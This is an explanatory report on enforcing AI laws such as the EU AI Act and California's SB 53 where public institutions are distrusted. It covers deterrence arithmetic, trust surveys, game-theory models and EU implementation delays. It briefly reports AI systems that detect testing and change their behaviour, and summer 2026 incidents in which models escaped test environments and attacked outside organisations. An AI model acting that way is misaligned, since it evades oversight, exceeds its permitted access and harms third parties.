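# Enforcing AI rules where public institutions are not trusted

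## What does enforcing an AI rule require, and what does low trust change?

An AI rule is a legal duty on the people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Two of the best-known sets of AI rules are the European Union's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 for all its member states, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. To enforce a rule, an authority must have the power to apply it, and must then notice a breach, prove it, impose a penalty, collect the money and make the firm correct the violation. These steps form the enforcement chain. If any step fails, there is an implementation gap between what the law requires and what authorities and firms do.

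Many governments must rely on public bodies to carry out this chain even though citizens, companies or the bodies' own staff do not trust them. Institutional trust is people's expectation that a public body will act competently, honestly and fairly. A low-trust setting is a country or an industry where many of the people concerned do not expect this.

### From a written duty to a changed model

Both laws require developers to assess their models for serious risks and report the results. The EU requirement applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Under the legal text in activemind.legal's *Article 55*, these providers must test their models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. Those risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents,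 cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). California's requirement applies to companies with more than $500m in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish its assessment of catastrophic risks, with the results, by the time it offers a new model to others, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*.

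Enforcement starts with a designated authority. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the duty on general-purpose models. National competent authorities, named by each member state, handle most other AI systems. (The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the duty on advanced models already applies.) In California the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General brings the court cases. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that private parties cannot sue over a missing or false report, so enforcement stops if the Attorney General decides not to bring a case. A designated authority also needs enforcement capacity: staff, money, expertise, legal powers and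 access to the models.

Detection is harder for this duty than for most, because a risk assessment that never took place leaves little trace outside the company. The EU has set up a complaint tool, a confidential whistleblower tool and a panel of 60 independent experts, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, a breach anyone could check online. The other asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation, which are much harder for the authority to observe directly. By November the Commission was relying on companies for a basic count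 of safety incidents. It was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many they had had and where these had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

To prove a breach, the authority must show that the assessment was missing, false or inadequate. On paper, the EU has wide powers to investigate this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and can order the company to switch off any logging that would let it monitor their testing. They can also appoint outside experts, after checking for business ties with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

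Using these powers takes equipment and skill, and the Commission is still acquiring both. It is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely only on providers' statements, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. An open letter that Uuk summarises criticises the Act because its most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that even a competent test can understate the risk, because advanced systems increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. California's SB 53 provides for less checking. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) notes that it leaves out third-party audits, which are checks by a body that is neither the firm nor the regulator. An earlier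 bill included them, but the governor vetoed it.

The next step is the sanction. Before fining a provider, the European Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to act. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. California's maximum penalty is $1m per violation.

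Once a fine is final, the Commission has a separate five-year period to enforce payment, which pauses while a court has suspended payment.

A company can pay a fine in full without changing its model, so enforcement is complete only when the problem is corrected. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can seek correction before imposing a fine, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding of a breach, before opening formal proceedings.

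### When a penalty deters

The economics of crime offers a simple condition for when such a chain changes behaviour. A firm complies for fear of penalties only if

chance of paying × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

A violator pays a fine only if the authority detects the breach, then proves it, then collects the money, so the chance of paying is the product of the chances of success at each step.

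Suppose a developer saves €2m in staff time, computing and weeks of delay by skipping the risk assessment, and the fine is €15m. The developer breaks even if the chance of paying the fine is 2 ÷ 15, or 13.3%. Suppose also that the authority detects half of all breaches, proves 40% of those and collects half of the fines it imposes. (These rates are invented for the example; the €15m comes from the AI Act.) The chance of paying is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. The expected penalty is €1.5m, so the developer gains €0.5m on average by breaking the rule.

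None of the three rates looks alarming alone, so enforcement can fail without anyone noticing. A fairly small improvement would restore deterrence. It would be enough to raise the rate of proof from 40% to just over 53%, or either detection or collection from 50% to just over 67%, or the fine to above €20m. Legislators can vote for a higher fine quickly, whereas better proof takes years of hiring, which may explain why AI laws tend to have high maximum fines. But no fine is large enough to deter violations if the authority never detects them or never collects the fines.

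The maximum EU fine also depends on the size of the firm. The €15m ceiling applies only to providers with turnover up to €500m. For a company with turnover of €10bn, the ceiling is €300m, and a 10% chance of paying that amount is an expected fine of €30m. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate and may impose much less than the maximum. In California, by contrast, a company that gained $2m from a single violation would profit even if it were certain to pay the $1m penalty.

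The condition leaves out many factors, of which loss of market access is probably the most important for a large developer. If skipping the assessment also carried a 1% chance of losing €100m in European sales, the expected cost of skipping it in the example would rise from €1.5m to €2.5m, and complying would then be cheaper.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues give reasons to expect less from reputation, even though it should push the same way. Buyers cannot tell a careful developer from one that uses the same language in its marketing, so they discount everyone's claims. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that they cite, 73% thought that firms with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Honest reporting can even hurt a company, since documenting its model's weaknesses reveals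 them to regulators, rivals and people suing it.

Some people also comply because they feel bound by the law or think the danger is real. The formula omits these motives, which might lead an engineer to refuse to sign a false report. It also omits the firm's uncertainty about the true odds of being fined. A firm acts on its own estimate, which may be close to zero if it has never seen a fine.

That guess also includes what the authority will do in the future. A credible commitment is a promise to apply a rule that others believe because breaking the promise would be difficult or would hurt whoever made it. Suppose an authority has a 20% chance of making a violator pay, so the expected penalty is €3m and the rule binds. If the developer sees even odds that the next government will drop the case, its estimate of that chance falls back to 10% and the rule stops binding, even though officials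 haven't yet changed what they do. For the commitment to be credible, a company must also believe that an honest report will not bring it a politically motivated punishment.

Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, applies the idea to the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Mukunda argues that companies can plan around rules they dislike, but not around rules that may change every four years. This opinion article does not measure how firms respond, but its reasoning follows from the arithmetic.

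### Trust and trustworthiness

A public body is trustworthy if it acts competently, honestly and fairly, whatever people believe about it. People can trust a body that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. The table uses the example of an imaginary AI office that receives a developer's risk report.

| | People trust the office | People distrust the office |
|---|---|---|
| The office is trustworthy | It tests the model, finds a flaw, and the developer and the public accept the finding. | It runs the same test and finds the same flaw, but half the country dismisses the result as party politics. |
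| The office is not trustworthy | It approves the report unread, and users relax. | It sells approvals, and everyone knows. |

Aviation offers a real case of misplaced trust. Mukunda recounts how Boeing lobbied for a more relaxed Federal Aviation Administration, the US air-safety regulator. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX then killed 346 people. Misplaced trust in an AI regulator could last longer, because a crash exposes a lax inspector quickly, while a skipped risk assessment may go unnoticed for years. The table also implies that persuading people to trust an office more helps only if the office deserves it, since public suspicion offers some protection where officials sell approvals.

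Opinion polls measure whether people trust an institution, but give little evidence of whether it deserves that trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, is the source of the most quoted American figure. It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. In between, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Democrats may have been reacting partly to real damage, since Mukunda writes that the government's own AI testing body has lost much of its technical staff, but that would hardly explain why Republicans grew more confident.

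Trust depends on who governs in other countries too. In most of the 25 countries covered by *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), supporters of the governing party had more trust than other people. Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In a different set of 12 countries, covered by Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), it ranged from about eight in ten in Pakistan and Bangladesh to roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Low trust is therefore far from universal, and these answers don't show whether a country has an office able to examine a model.

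Many people evidently want AI regulated even though they doubt the institutions that now regulate it. *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows* (Weingarten, 2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* found majority support for an independent AI authority in all 11 countries of a 2024 survey.

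### Three low-trust settings

"Low trust" covers at least three situations, and they damage the chain at different points.

In some places the law names a regulator that has few staff, almost no budget and no means of testing a model. The chance that it detects a violation is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty, whatever maximum the statute sets. Companies that expect no enforcement from such a regulator are right, and a campaign to improve its image would not help because the problem is a lack of capacity.

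Elsewhere the agency has powers and staff, but many people believe that it is corrupt or that the industry has captured it, so that it puts companies' interests before the public's. The problem there is how officials choose whom to inspect and fine. A developer may fear that honestly reporting a serious risk will bring a penalty that a better-connected rival would escape, so staying silent seems safer. An employee who knows that a report is false may stay silent for the same reason. More money and wider powers could make matters worse if the agency is biased, because it could then treat more companies unfairly.

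The remaining setting is a capable state whose public is divided. The authority can detect and prove a breach, and a court can make the company pay, but a large part of the population does not believe the finding. Trust in what American officials publish is already very low. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* reports that the share of adults who trust information from federal agencies fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre that ran the survey with USAFacts, found drops even on everyday subjects, from 26% to 18% for inflation and from 26% to 16% for health care. The survey did not ask about findings on AI models, but a federal warning that a model is dangerous would reach the same public. A court can collect a fine whether or not the public believes the finding, but a warning works only if users and business customers act on it.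 Disbelief could also end the rule after the next election, if voters who think the case was political elect a government that promises to end it.

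## Does public distrust make rules harder to enforce?

Public distrust weakens some steps of enforcement but makes little difference to others, and regulators may even work harder when users are sceptical of them. Countries where people distrust public institutions tend to have more regulation than others, and many of their citizens want more still. This is hard to square with the common claim that rules fail without such trust, since voters in these countries should then see little point in asking the state to regulate.

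### Why distrustful countries have more rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) explains this pattern with a model in which people know that officials are corrupt but fear dishonest businesses more.

In the model, people grow up civic or uncivic, depending on what their family teaches. Each person can then open a business or do routine work, which earns nothing and harms nobody. A business produces between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If its owner is uncivic, the business also does harm, for example through pollution or dangerous products, and the harm always exceeds what it produces. The population votes on whether opening a business should require an official's permission.

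The officials come from the same population as the applicants. They cannot tell a harmful applicant from a harmless one, so civic officials refuse everybody. Uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe of 0.5, the amount that earns them the most. Civic applicants refuse to pay, so the only businesses that open under regulation belong to uncivic people who met an uncivic official and expected to produce more than the bribe.

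Suppose that everyone is uncivic and each business does harm worth 1.5 (an invented figure; the model only requires more than 1). Without regulation, everyone opens a business and produces 0.5 on average, so society loses 1 per person. With corrupt regulation, only the more productive half pay the bribe and open. They produce 0.75 each and do 1.5 of harm, so the loss averaged over everyone falls to 0.375. Corrupt regulation prevents more than 60% of the loss because the bribe keeps the other half out. A complete ban would prevent all of it, so voters want even stricter control although they know that officials take bribes.

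If everyone is civic, regulation prevents no harm and blocks useful businesses, so voters reject it. When harm is set to 1.5, they choose regulation if less than about 63% of the population is civic.

In the model, a country can settle into either of two stable outcomes: high trust with little regulation, or low trust with heavy and corrupt regulation. Under corrupt regulation, uncivic people earn more because they can pay and collect bribes, so families have a reason to raise uncivic children. Without regulation, civic people do slightly better because in the model they are slightly more productive.

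To test this, Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries. They measured distrust by the share of people who told the World Values Survey that one can't be too careful in dealing with others. They measured regulation mainly by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in these entry rules, and the link remained after they controlled for income, education and population. The link with the rigidity of employment law was weaker, with distrust accounting for 11% of the variation.

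Answers from individuals are broadly consistent with the model, though they support only the narrower claim that distrust of officials does not seem to put people off state control. Suspicion of business makes people want state control, and those who distrusted large companies, or other people, were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility. Distrust of civil servants made no clear difference. In a separate 2006 survey of post-communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy. American opinion on AI looks similar, as most people want more regulation but doubt the government can provide it.

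This evidence has serious limits. The correlation between distrust and regulation does not hold among the poor countries in the sample, where weak agencies are most common. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to former communist countries that had little regulation and much distrust because they were still adjusting. They also infer causation rather than demonstrate it, since almost anything that changes trust could also change regulation directly. Their closest thing to an experiment is the end of communism. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 percentage points more in the former communist countries than in rich democracies, but so much else changed in those years that the effect of regulation is hard to isolate.

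The biggest problem with applying the study to AI is probably how it measures regulation. The number of steps to open a business shows what a state requires on paper but not whether anyone complies, and in the model's bad outcome officials sell exemptions. The study gives good reason to think that a distrustful country can pass strict AI rules and keep them popular, but little evidence on whether developers would obey them.

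### Obedience, fairness and power

The best-known argument that trust encourages obedience comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler. His *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which draws on interviews with Chicago residents, argues that people comply largely because they regard the authorities as legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed. They judge this mostly by whether officials listen to them, apply the rules evenly and treat them with respect. People can accept a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair. The EU AI Act includes a procedure of this kind, the provider's right to answer preliminary findings, although its drafters would have needed it for ordinary legal reasons anyway.

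In 2008, the psychologist Erich Kirchler and colleagues proposed the "slippery slope" framework of tax compliance. In this framework, people pay tax either voluntarily, because they trust the authorities, or under enforcement, because the authorities have the power to catch and punish evaders. When both trust and power are low, compliance falls.

Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations*, tested the framework on 14,509 people on five continents. Participants read scenarios about tax authorities and said what they would do. In societies with very different economies and political systems, both trust and power increased the tax people intended to pay and reduced intended evasion. The two interacted negatively, so extra power made less difference where trust was already high, and vice versa. A distrusted authority can therefore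 still increase compliance by becoming better at catching evaders, but power increased voluntary compliance only when people trusted the authorities.

The experiment measured intentions in imagined situations, and people may behave differently with their own money. It also studied individuals, whereas the EU's obligations for advanced models apply to a few large companies.

Getting companies to comply should in some ways depend less on trust than getting individuals to comply. A tax office cannot audit millions of households, so it needs most of them to pay voluntarily. An AI regulator that supervises a few dozen developers could examine every one. Executives with a legal department can also estimate the odds of a fine, and the public's opinion of the regulator affects that estimate only if it changes the odds.

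But a company has its own reasons to trust or distrust a regulator. If it expects officials to leak its source code or favour a rival, it will probably contest every request for access. The tax findings may also apply to how well companies do the work that rules require. A regulator can force a developer to submit a risk assessment, but it is much harder to force the developer's staff to look for dangers the regulator has not thought of. Getting staff to do that requires something close to voluntary compliance, so a powerful but distrusted regulator might receive all the documents on time and learn little from them. No experiment on the scale of the tax study appears to have tested this with AI companies.

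### Why blind trust can weaken a regulator

Tyler and Kirchler focus mainly on the people who must obey the rules. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) ask what would make regulators enforce them. In their game, users adopt or refuse an AI product, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators either enforce the rules or avoid the expense of doing so. The game is evolutionary, meaning that players are assumed to copy whatever has worked better for others in their position.

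In the simulations with cheap enforcement, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs 0.5, and an unsafe developer loses 1.5 if the regulator enforces the rules. The regulator also receives 4 when a user adopts, because regulators in the model are funded only if people use AI. Enforcing costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5.

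| Developer and regulator | Developer earns if users adopt | Regulator earns if users adopt regardless | Regulator earns if users adopt only when it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe product, regulator enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe product, regulator does nothing | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe product, regulator enforces | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe product, regulator does nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Developers do better with a safe product if the regulator enforces the rules, and with an unsafe one otherwise. When users adopt AI no matter what, the regulator always earns more by not enforcing the rules. Regulators that enforce start to copy those that don't, and developers stop paying for safety. A larger fine would not help, because no regulator would impose it. Users then either keep using an unsafe product, if it is still worth having, or give up on AI altogether.

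The last column shows what changes when users know each regulator's reputation and adopt only under a good one. A regulator that does nothing now receives nothing, so enforcing pays. If all developers are already safe, the condition is

share of users who adopt on these terms × funding per adoption > cost of enforcement.

With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, one user in eight behaving this way is enough, even if all the others refuse AI entirely. In this model, distrust is useful as long as it responds to what the regulator does.

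Alalawi and colleagues also tried giving regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers, but regulators can't earn it when developers behave safely. In one set of simulations, the bonus was worth 1.5 after subtracting the cost of punishment, so enforcement was worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers were unsafe. Once developers had become safer, regulators relaxed enforcement, unsafe products returned, and the cycle began again.

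If enforcement is too expensive, even discerning users cannot make it worthwhile for a regulator. When enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator loses 1 by supervising a safe developer and nothing by staying inactive. Such high costs may well be realistic for the most advanced models, since testing them takes a lot of computing power and people whom the developers also want to hire.

The incentive in the last column depends on two assumptions, that regulators lose money when people refuse AI and that users know which regulators are good. The European Commission's AI Office is not funded by a share of AI sales, and an agency with a fixed budget has no such incentive. Sceptical users would then have to work through politicians, who can cut a budget or replace a director. Confidence that rises or falls with the party in power, as it does in the United States, also gives a regulator no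 reason to improve. Hospitals and banks that buy AI systems could be more discerning than the general public, since they can ask who tested a product and refuse to buy it without an answer.

### Who tells the users?

Several later models relax these assumptions. All are calculations or simulations rather than observations of real regulators, so they are most useful for showing what a result depends on.

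*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to a model of AI governance. These commentators can either pay to investigate or guess. If they reliably investigate developers, users can avoid unsafe products, so developers build safely even though regulators stop enforcing. If they investigate regulators instead, enforcement is still needed, and it usually continues as long as regulators can afford it.

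A commentator benefits from investigating only if it costs less than the expected damage from a wrong guess. Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, and a commentator gains 1 unit of reputation for a correct recommendation and loses 1 for a mistake. If all users follow the commentators' advice, investigating is then worthwhile up to a cost of 1. Checking whether a company has published a document costs a newspaper little, but testing a model for dangerous abilities costs far more. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) likewise finds that media pressure fails if reports are unreliable, or if either reading them or building safely costs too much. A country whose press is as weak as its regulator would gain little from using the media as a substitute.

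*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates trust from adoption by defining trust as checking less often, so a person can use a product every day and still not trust it much. In this version, a fixed penalty for unsafe products replaces the regulator as a player. In the long run, either users refuse unsafe AI, almost everyone uses unsafe AI, or almost everyone uses safe AI. The last outcome requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and checks easy enough for users to make at least occasionally.

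In some simulations, the penalty for unsafe behaviour was only 0.1, while safety cost developers 0.5. When checks cost users little, developers still became safe, because users caught unsafe behaviour and left. When a check cost 0.5, developers swung between safe and unsafe behaviour. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users eventually abandoned the product. Vigilant customers can therefore make up for weak penalties, but only for faults they can find easily. An ordinary user has no easy way to discover whether a developer tested if its model could help someone make biological weapons.

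In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had AI language models play the user, the developer and the regulator in the game of Alalawi and colleagues. When the players were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, users who trusted only good regulators encouraged enforcement and safe development in single-round games, but the same rule led to low trust with copies of Mistral Large. Both models are now old, and their choices are weak evidence about human officials. Still, the different results suggest that the benefit of trusting only good regulators depends on both the incentives and how the players respond to them.

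*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) models the drug industry and finds that once almost all companies have stopped complying, restoring compliance within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have. The paper suggests the same may be true of AI, where companies might come to treat fines as a normal business expense. If so, an AI regulator that is lax in its first years will need tougher enforcement later to achieve the same result.

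### What Nigerian lawyers expect

In these models, distrust is a number. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, asked lawyers in Nigeria about the causes of distrust. Between February and June 2024, 27 lawyers completed an online questionnaire of mostly open questions. They belonged to a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had qualified between 2005 and 2007. In December 2024, seven more lawyers, from finance, insurance, financial technology and multinational companies, took part in a focus group.

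The lawyers had little confidence that Nigerian institutions could govern AI, and their main complaint was about competence. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand," one said. Others mentioned weak enforcement and officials who did not know the existing data protection law. A participant from a financial technology company said the company relied heavily on AI but had no formal AI policy. Another worked for a multinational whose AI policy came from the parent company, with no changes for Nigeria.

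Few of the lawyers seem to have concluded that regulation was pointless. They asked for clearer laws, human oversight of important decisions and rules adapted to local conditions, and one wanted mandatory transparency reports. As in the surveys that Aghion and colleagues used, low confidence in the state went together with demand for more state action. The lawyers also tended to expect people to trust AI regulation after seeing enforceable rules at work, which reverses the usual claim about trust.

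The participants were a small group of lawyers, who may be more inclined than most people to see law as the answer. Only about 7% of those invited completed the questionnaire, and they were probably the ones most interested in AI. Most worked in corporate and urban practice, so the study leaves out regulators, engineers and the rural Nigerians whom some participants worried about. It also records opinions rather than enforcement. Okoro and colleagues mention that a major Nigerian bank was fined hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024 for breaking the data protection law. The fine shows that an authority can impose a penalty in a country where informed people doubt public institutions, though one fine is not enough to show that the regulator is effective.

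### Which steps need the public

A regulator can do much of its work without public trust. Parliament can name an authority and give it powers. The authority can then demand documents, test a model and impose a fine, and a court can order the company to pay. These steps require money, skilled staff and working courts. Distrust may affect them indirectly, for example if good engineers refuse to work for an agency with a bad reputation.

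Complaints and testimony are different because people have to come forward. They are unlikely to do so if they expect the agency to ignore them or reveal their names to the company. In the earlier example of the skipped risk assessment, the rule binds if the chance of paying the fine is above 13.3%. Suppose the chance is 20% and half of detected breaches (an invented share) come to light through reports from the public or employees. If distrust stops half of those reports, the chance falls to 15% and the rule still binds. If it stops more than two-thirds of them, the rule no longer binds.

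Whose trust a regulator needs depends on the breach. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system may notice and complain, so enforcement against that kind of harm depends on ordinary people trusting the regulator. For a skipped risk assessment, the regulator mainly needs the trust of a few employees, which it could have even if it were unpopular with everyone else.

Political backing also needs some public support, but distrust of officials threatens that backing less than distrust that divides along party lines, which can end a rule at the next election. The surveys from Aghion and colleagues suggest that people can think badly of civil servants and still want the state to control business.

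A distrusted regulator would therefore do well to start with breaches it can prove from public documents or its own tests. These cases do not depend on witnesses, and they let potential witnesses see how the agency behaves. The AI Office's requests about missing training-data summaries are an example.

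## Why do AI laws exist on paper without working institutions?

Many AI rules have taken effect before anyone was ready to apply them. A parliament can pass a law with one vote, but the authority enforcing it then needs a budget, specialist staff, technical standards and often a further law of its own. Politicians also get attention for passing a law but very little for funding inspectors years later.

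### Europe's missing authorities

The AI Act gave the EU's 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name their national competent authorities. A week before the deadline, some had not confirmed their choice, as Pinto notes in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). In September, ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* reported that only seven states had appointed a regulator.

By November 2026, eleven states had made a final choice of authority, ten had made a provisional choice that still needed formal approval, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named none. These figures come from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), and the European Commission has confirmed them.

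In Denmark, the government's bill to set up supervision lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026, but the Act's labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes still took effect in August. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council pointed out that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The business federation Dansk Industri was also unhappy, because its members could not put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and wanted an authority that could tell them what the rules meant.

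Governments are also short of money and expertise. "Most member states are almost broke," said Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, in PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. Zenner added that governments were losing AI specialists to companies that paid far more, and that an authority without such specialists could not understand what companies told it.

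A government may be slow to name an authority to enforce the AI Act because some of the Act's rules bind the state. In 2025 Hungary introduced a law that allows facial recognition to monitor Pride events. Legal experts think the Act prohibits this, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. There is no evidence that this is why Hungary has named no authority, but a government in that position has little to gain from creating one quickly.

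The Commission can take a state to court for missing the deadline, but several governments would rather it waited. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected, Ireland supported a German suggestion to extend the deadline or allow a standstill period before any legal proceedings. In November 2026, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, was still asking the Commission to start proceedings against the states that were late.

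### The AI Office's first four months

The missing national authorities matter little for the most advanced models because the AI Office, which does exist, supervises them. Press reports differ on the Office's size. A Commission official said it had 145 people in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. The New York Times found about 40 people in AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The figures of 38, 36 and about 40 probably describe the same safety team.

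The Commission has asked for 38 more enforcement posts, but the request depends on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to these two teams, they would grow from 72 people to 110.

Seventy-two people might be enough to watch a handful of companies, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. But according to Mondaq, the Office's legal remit also covers AI systems that developers build on their own models, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The August requests about training data alone went to more than 30 companies, roughly one for each member of the compliance team.

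The Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. It has hired METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, to help assess the risk of losing control of AI. The contract is one of five covering different kinds of serious risk, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave the Office its first serious test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

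The EU AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

The European Commission followed up on 6 November with questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the two companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If that is right, a duty to report incidents cannot ensure that regulators learn of them all, because a company can only report what it has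 noticed.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some legal experts argue that it applies only to models already on the market, and these models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The companies could challenge this reading in court, so the Commission may prefer to argue instead that the escapes show a failure to assess risks properly.

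Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites anonymous sources who told Bloomberg that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or January. The Commission says it has only sent requests so far and is studying the answers. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, has called enforcement too weak. Four months is a short time to judge a new regulator, since even a strong case has to start with a request for documents. But companies are already estimating how the rules will be enforced, and Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

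The Office also needs a detailed account of what an adequate risk assessment contains before it can show that one was inadequate. The fullest account so far is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others have signed it, but Meta has not, and X has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Schwab and colleagues point out that the EU has no official technical standard for these models yet. The Office would have to rely on the Act's much more general wording in a case against a company that has not signed the code.

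### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The largest delay is to the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The main duties under these rules were due to start in August 2026. Most now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

In September 2025 a Commission official told the European Parliament that a general moratorium was not being considered. Two months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. It argued mainly that companies could not comply while the technical standards and official guidance were missing. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the two European bodies writing the standards had missed their autumn 2025 deadline and were aiming for the end of 2026.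 Industry had also lobbied hard for more time.

Critics answer that European institutions created the problem they later cited as a reason for delay. eTrade for all points out that the Commission itself missed a February 2026 legal deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. In EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), 31 civil society organisations accused the Commission of cheering on member states that missed their deadlines, and said its silence had encouraged governments to hesitate.

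The EU had a good reason to postpone the August 2026 deadline, since an authority that fined a hospital under a rule nobody had yet explained would deserve to lose in court and probably would. But the postponement also took pressure off the governments that had failed to name authorities, and companies learned that the EU will move a deadline if enough people miss it. Firms that had prepared early spent money that their slower competitors saved.

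The Commission is using some of the extra time. From December 2027, certain users of high-risk systems must assess how those systems could affect people's fundamental rights. Uuk reports that the AI Office has drafted a template for the assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. That leaves more than ten months to finish the template before the requirement applies.

### Duties without enforcers

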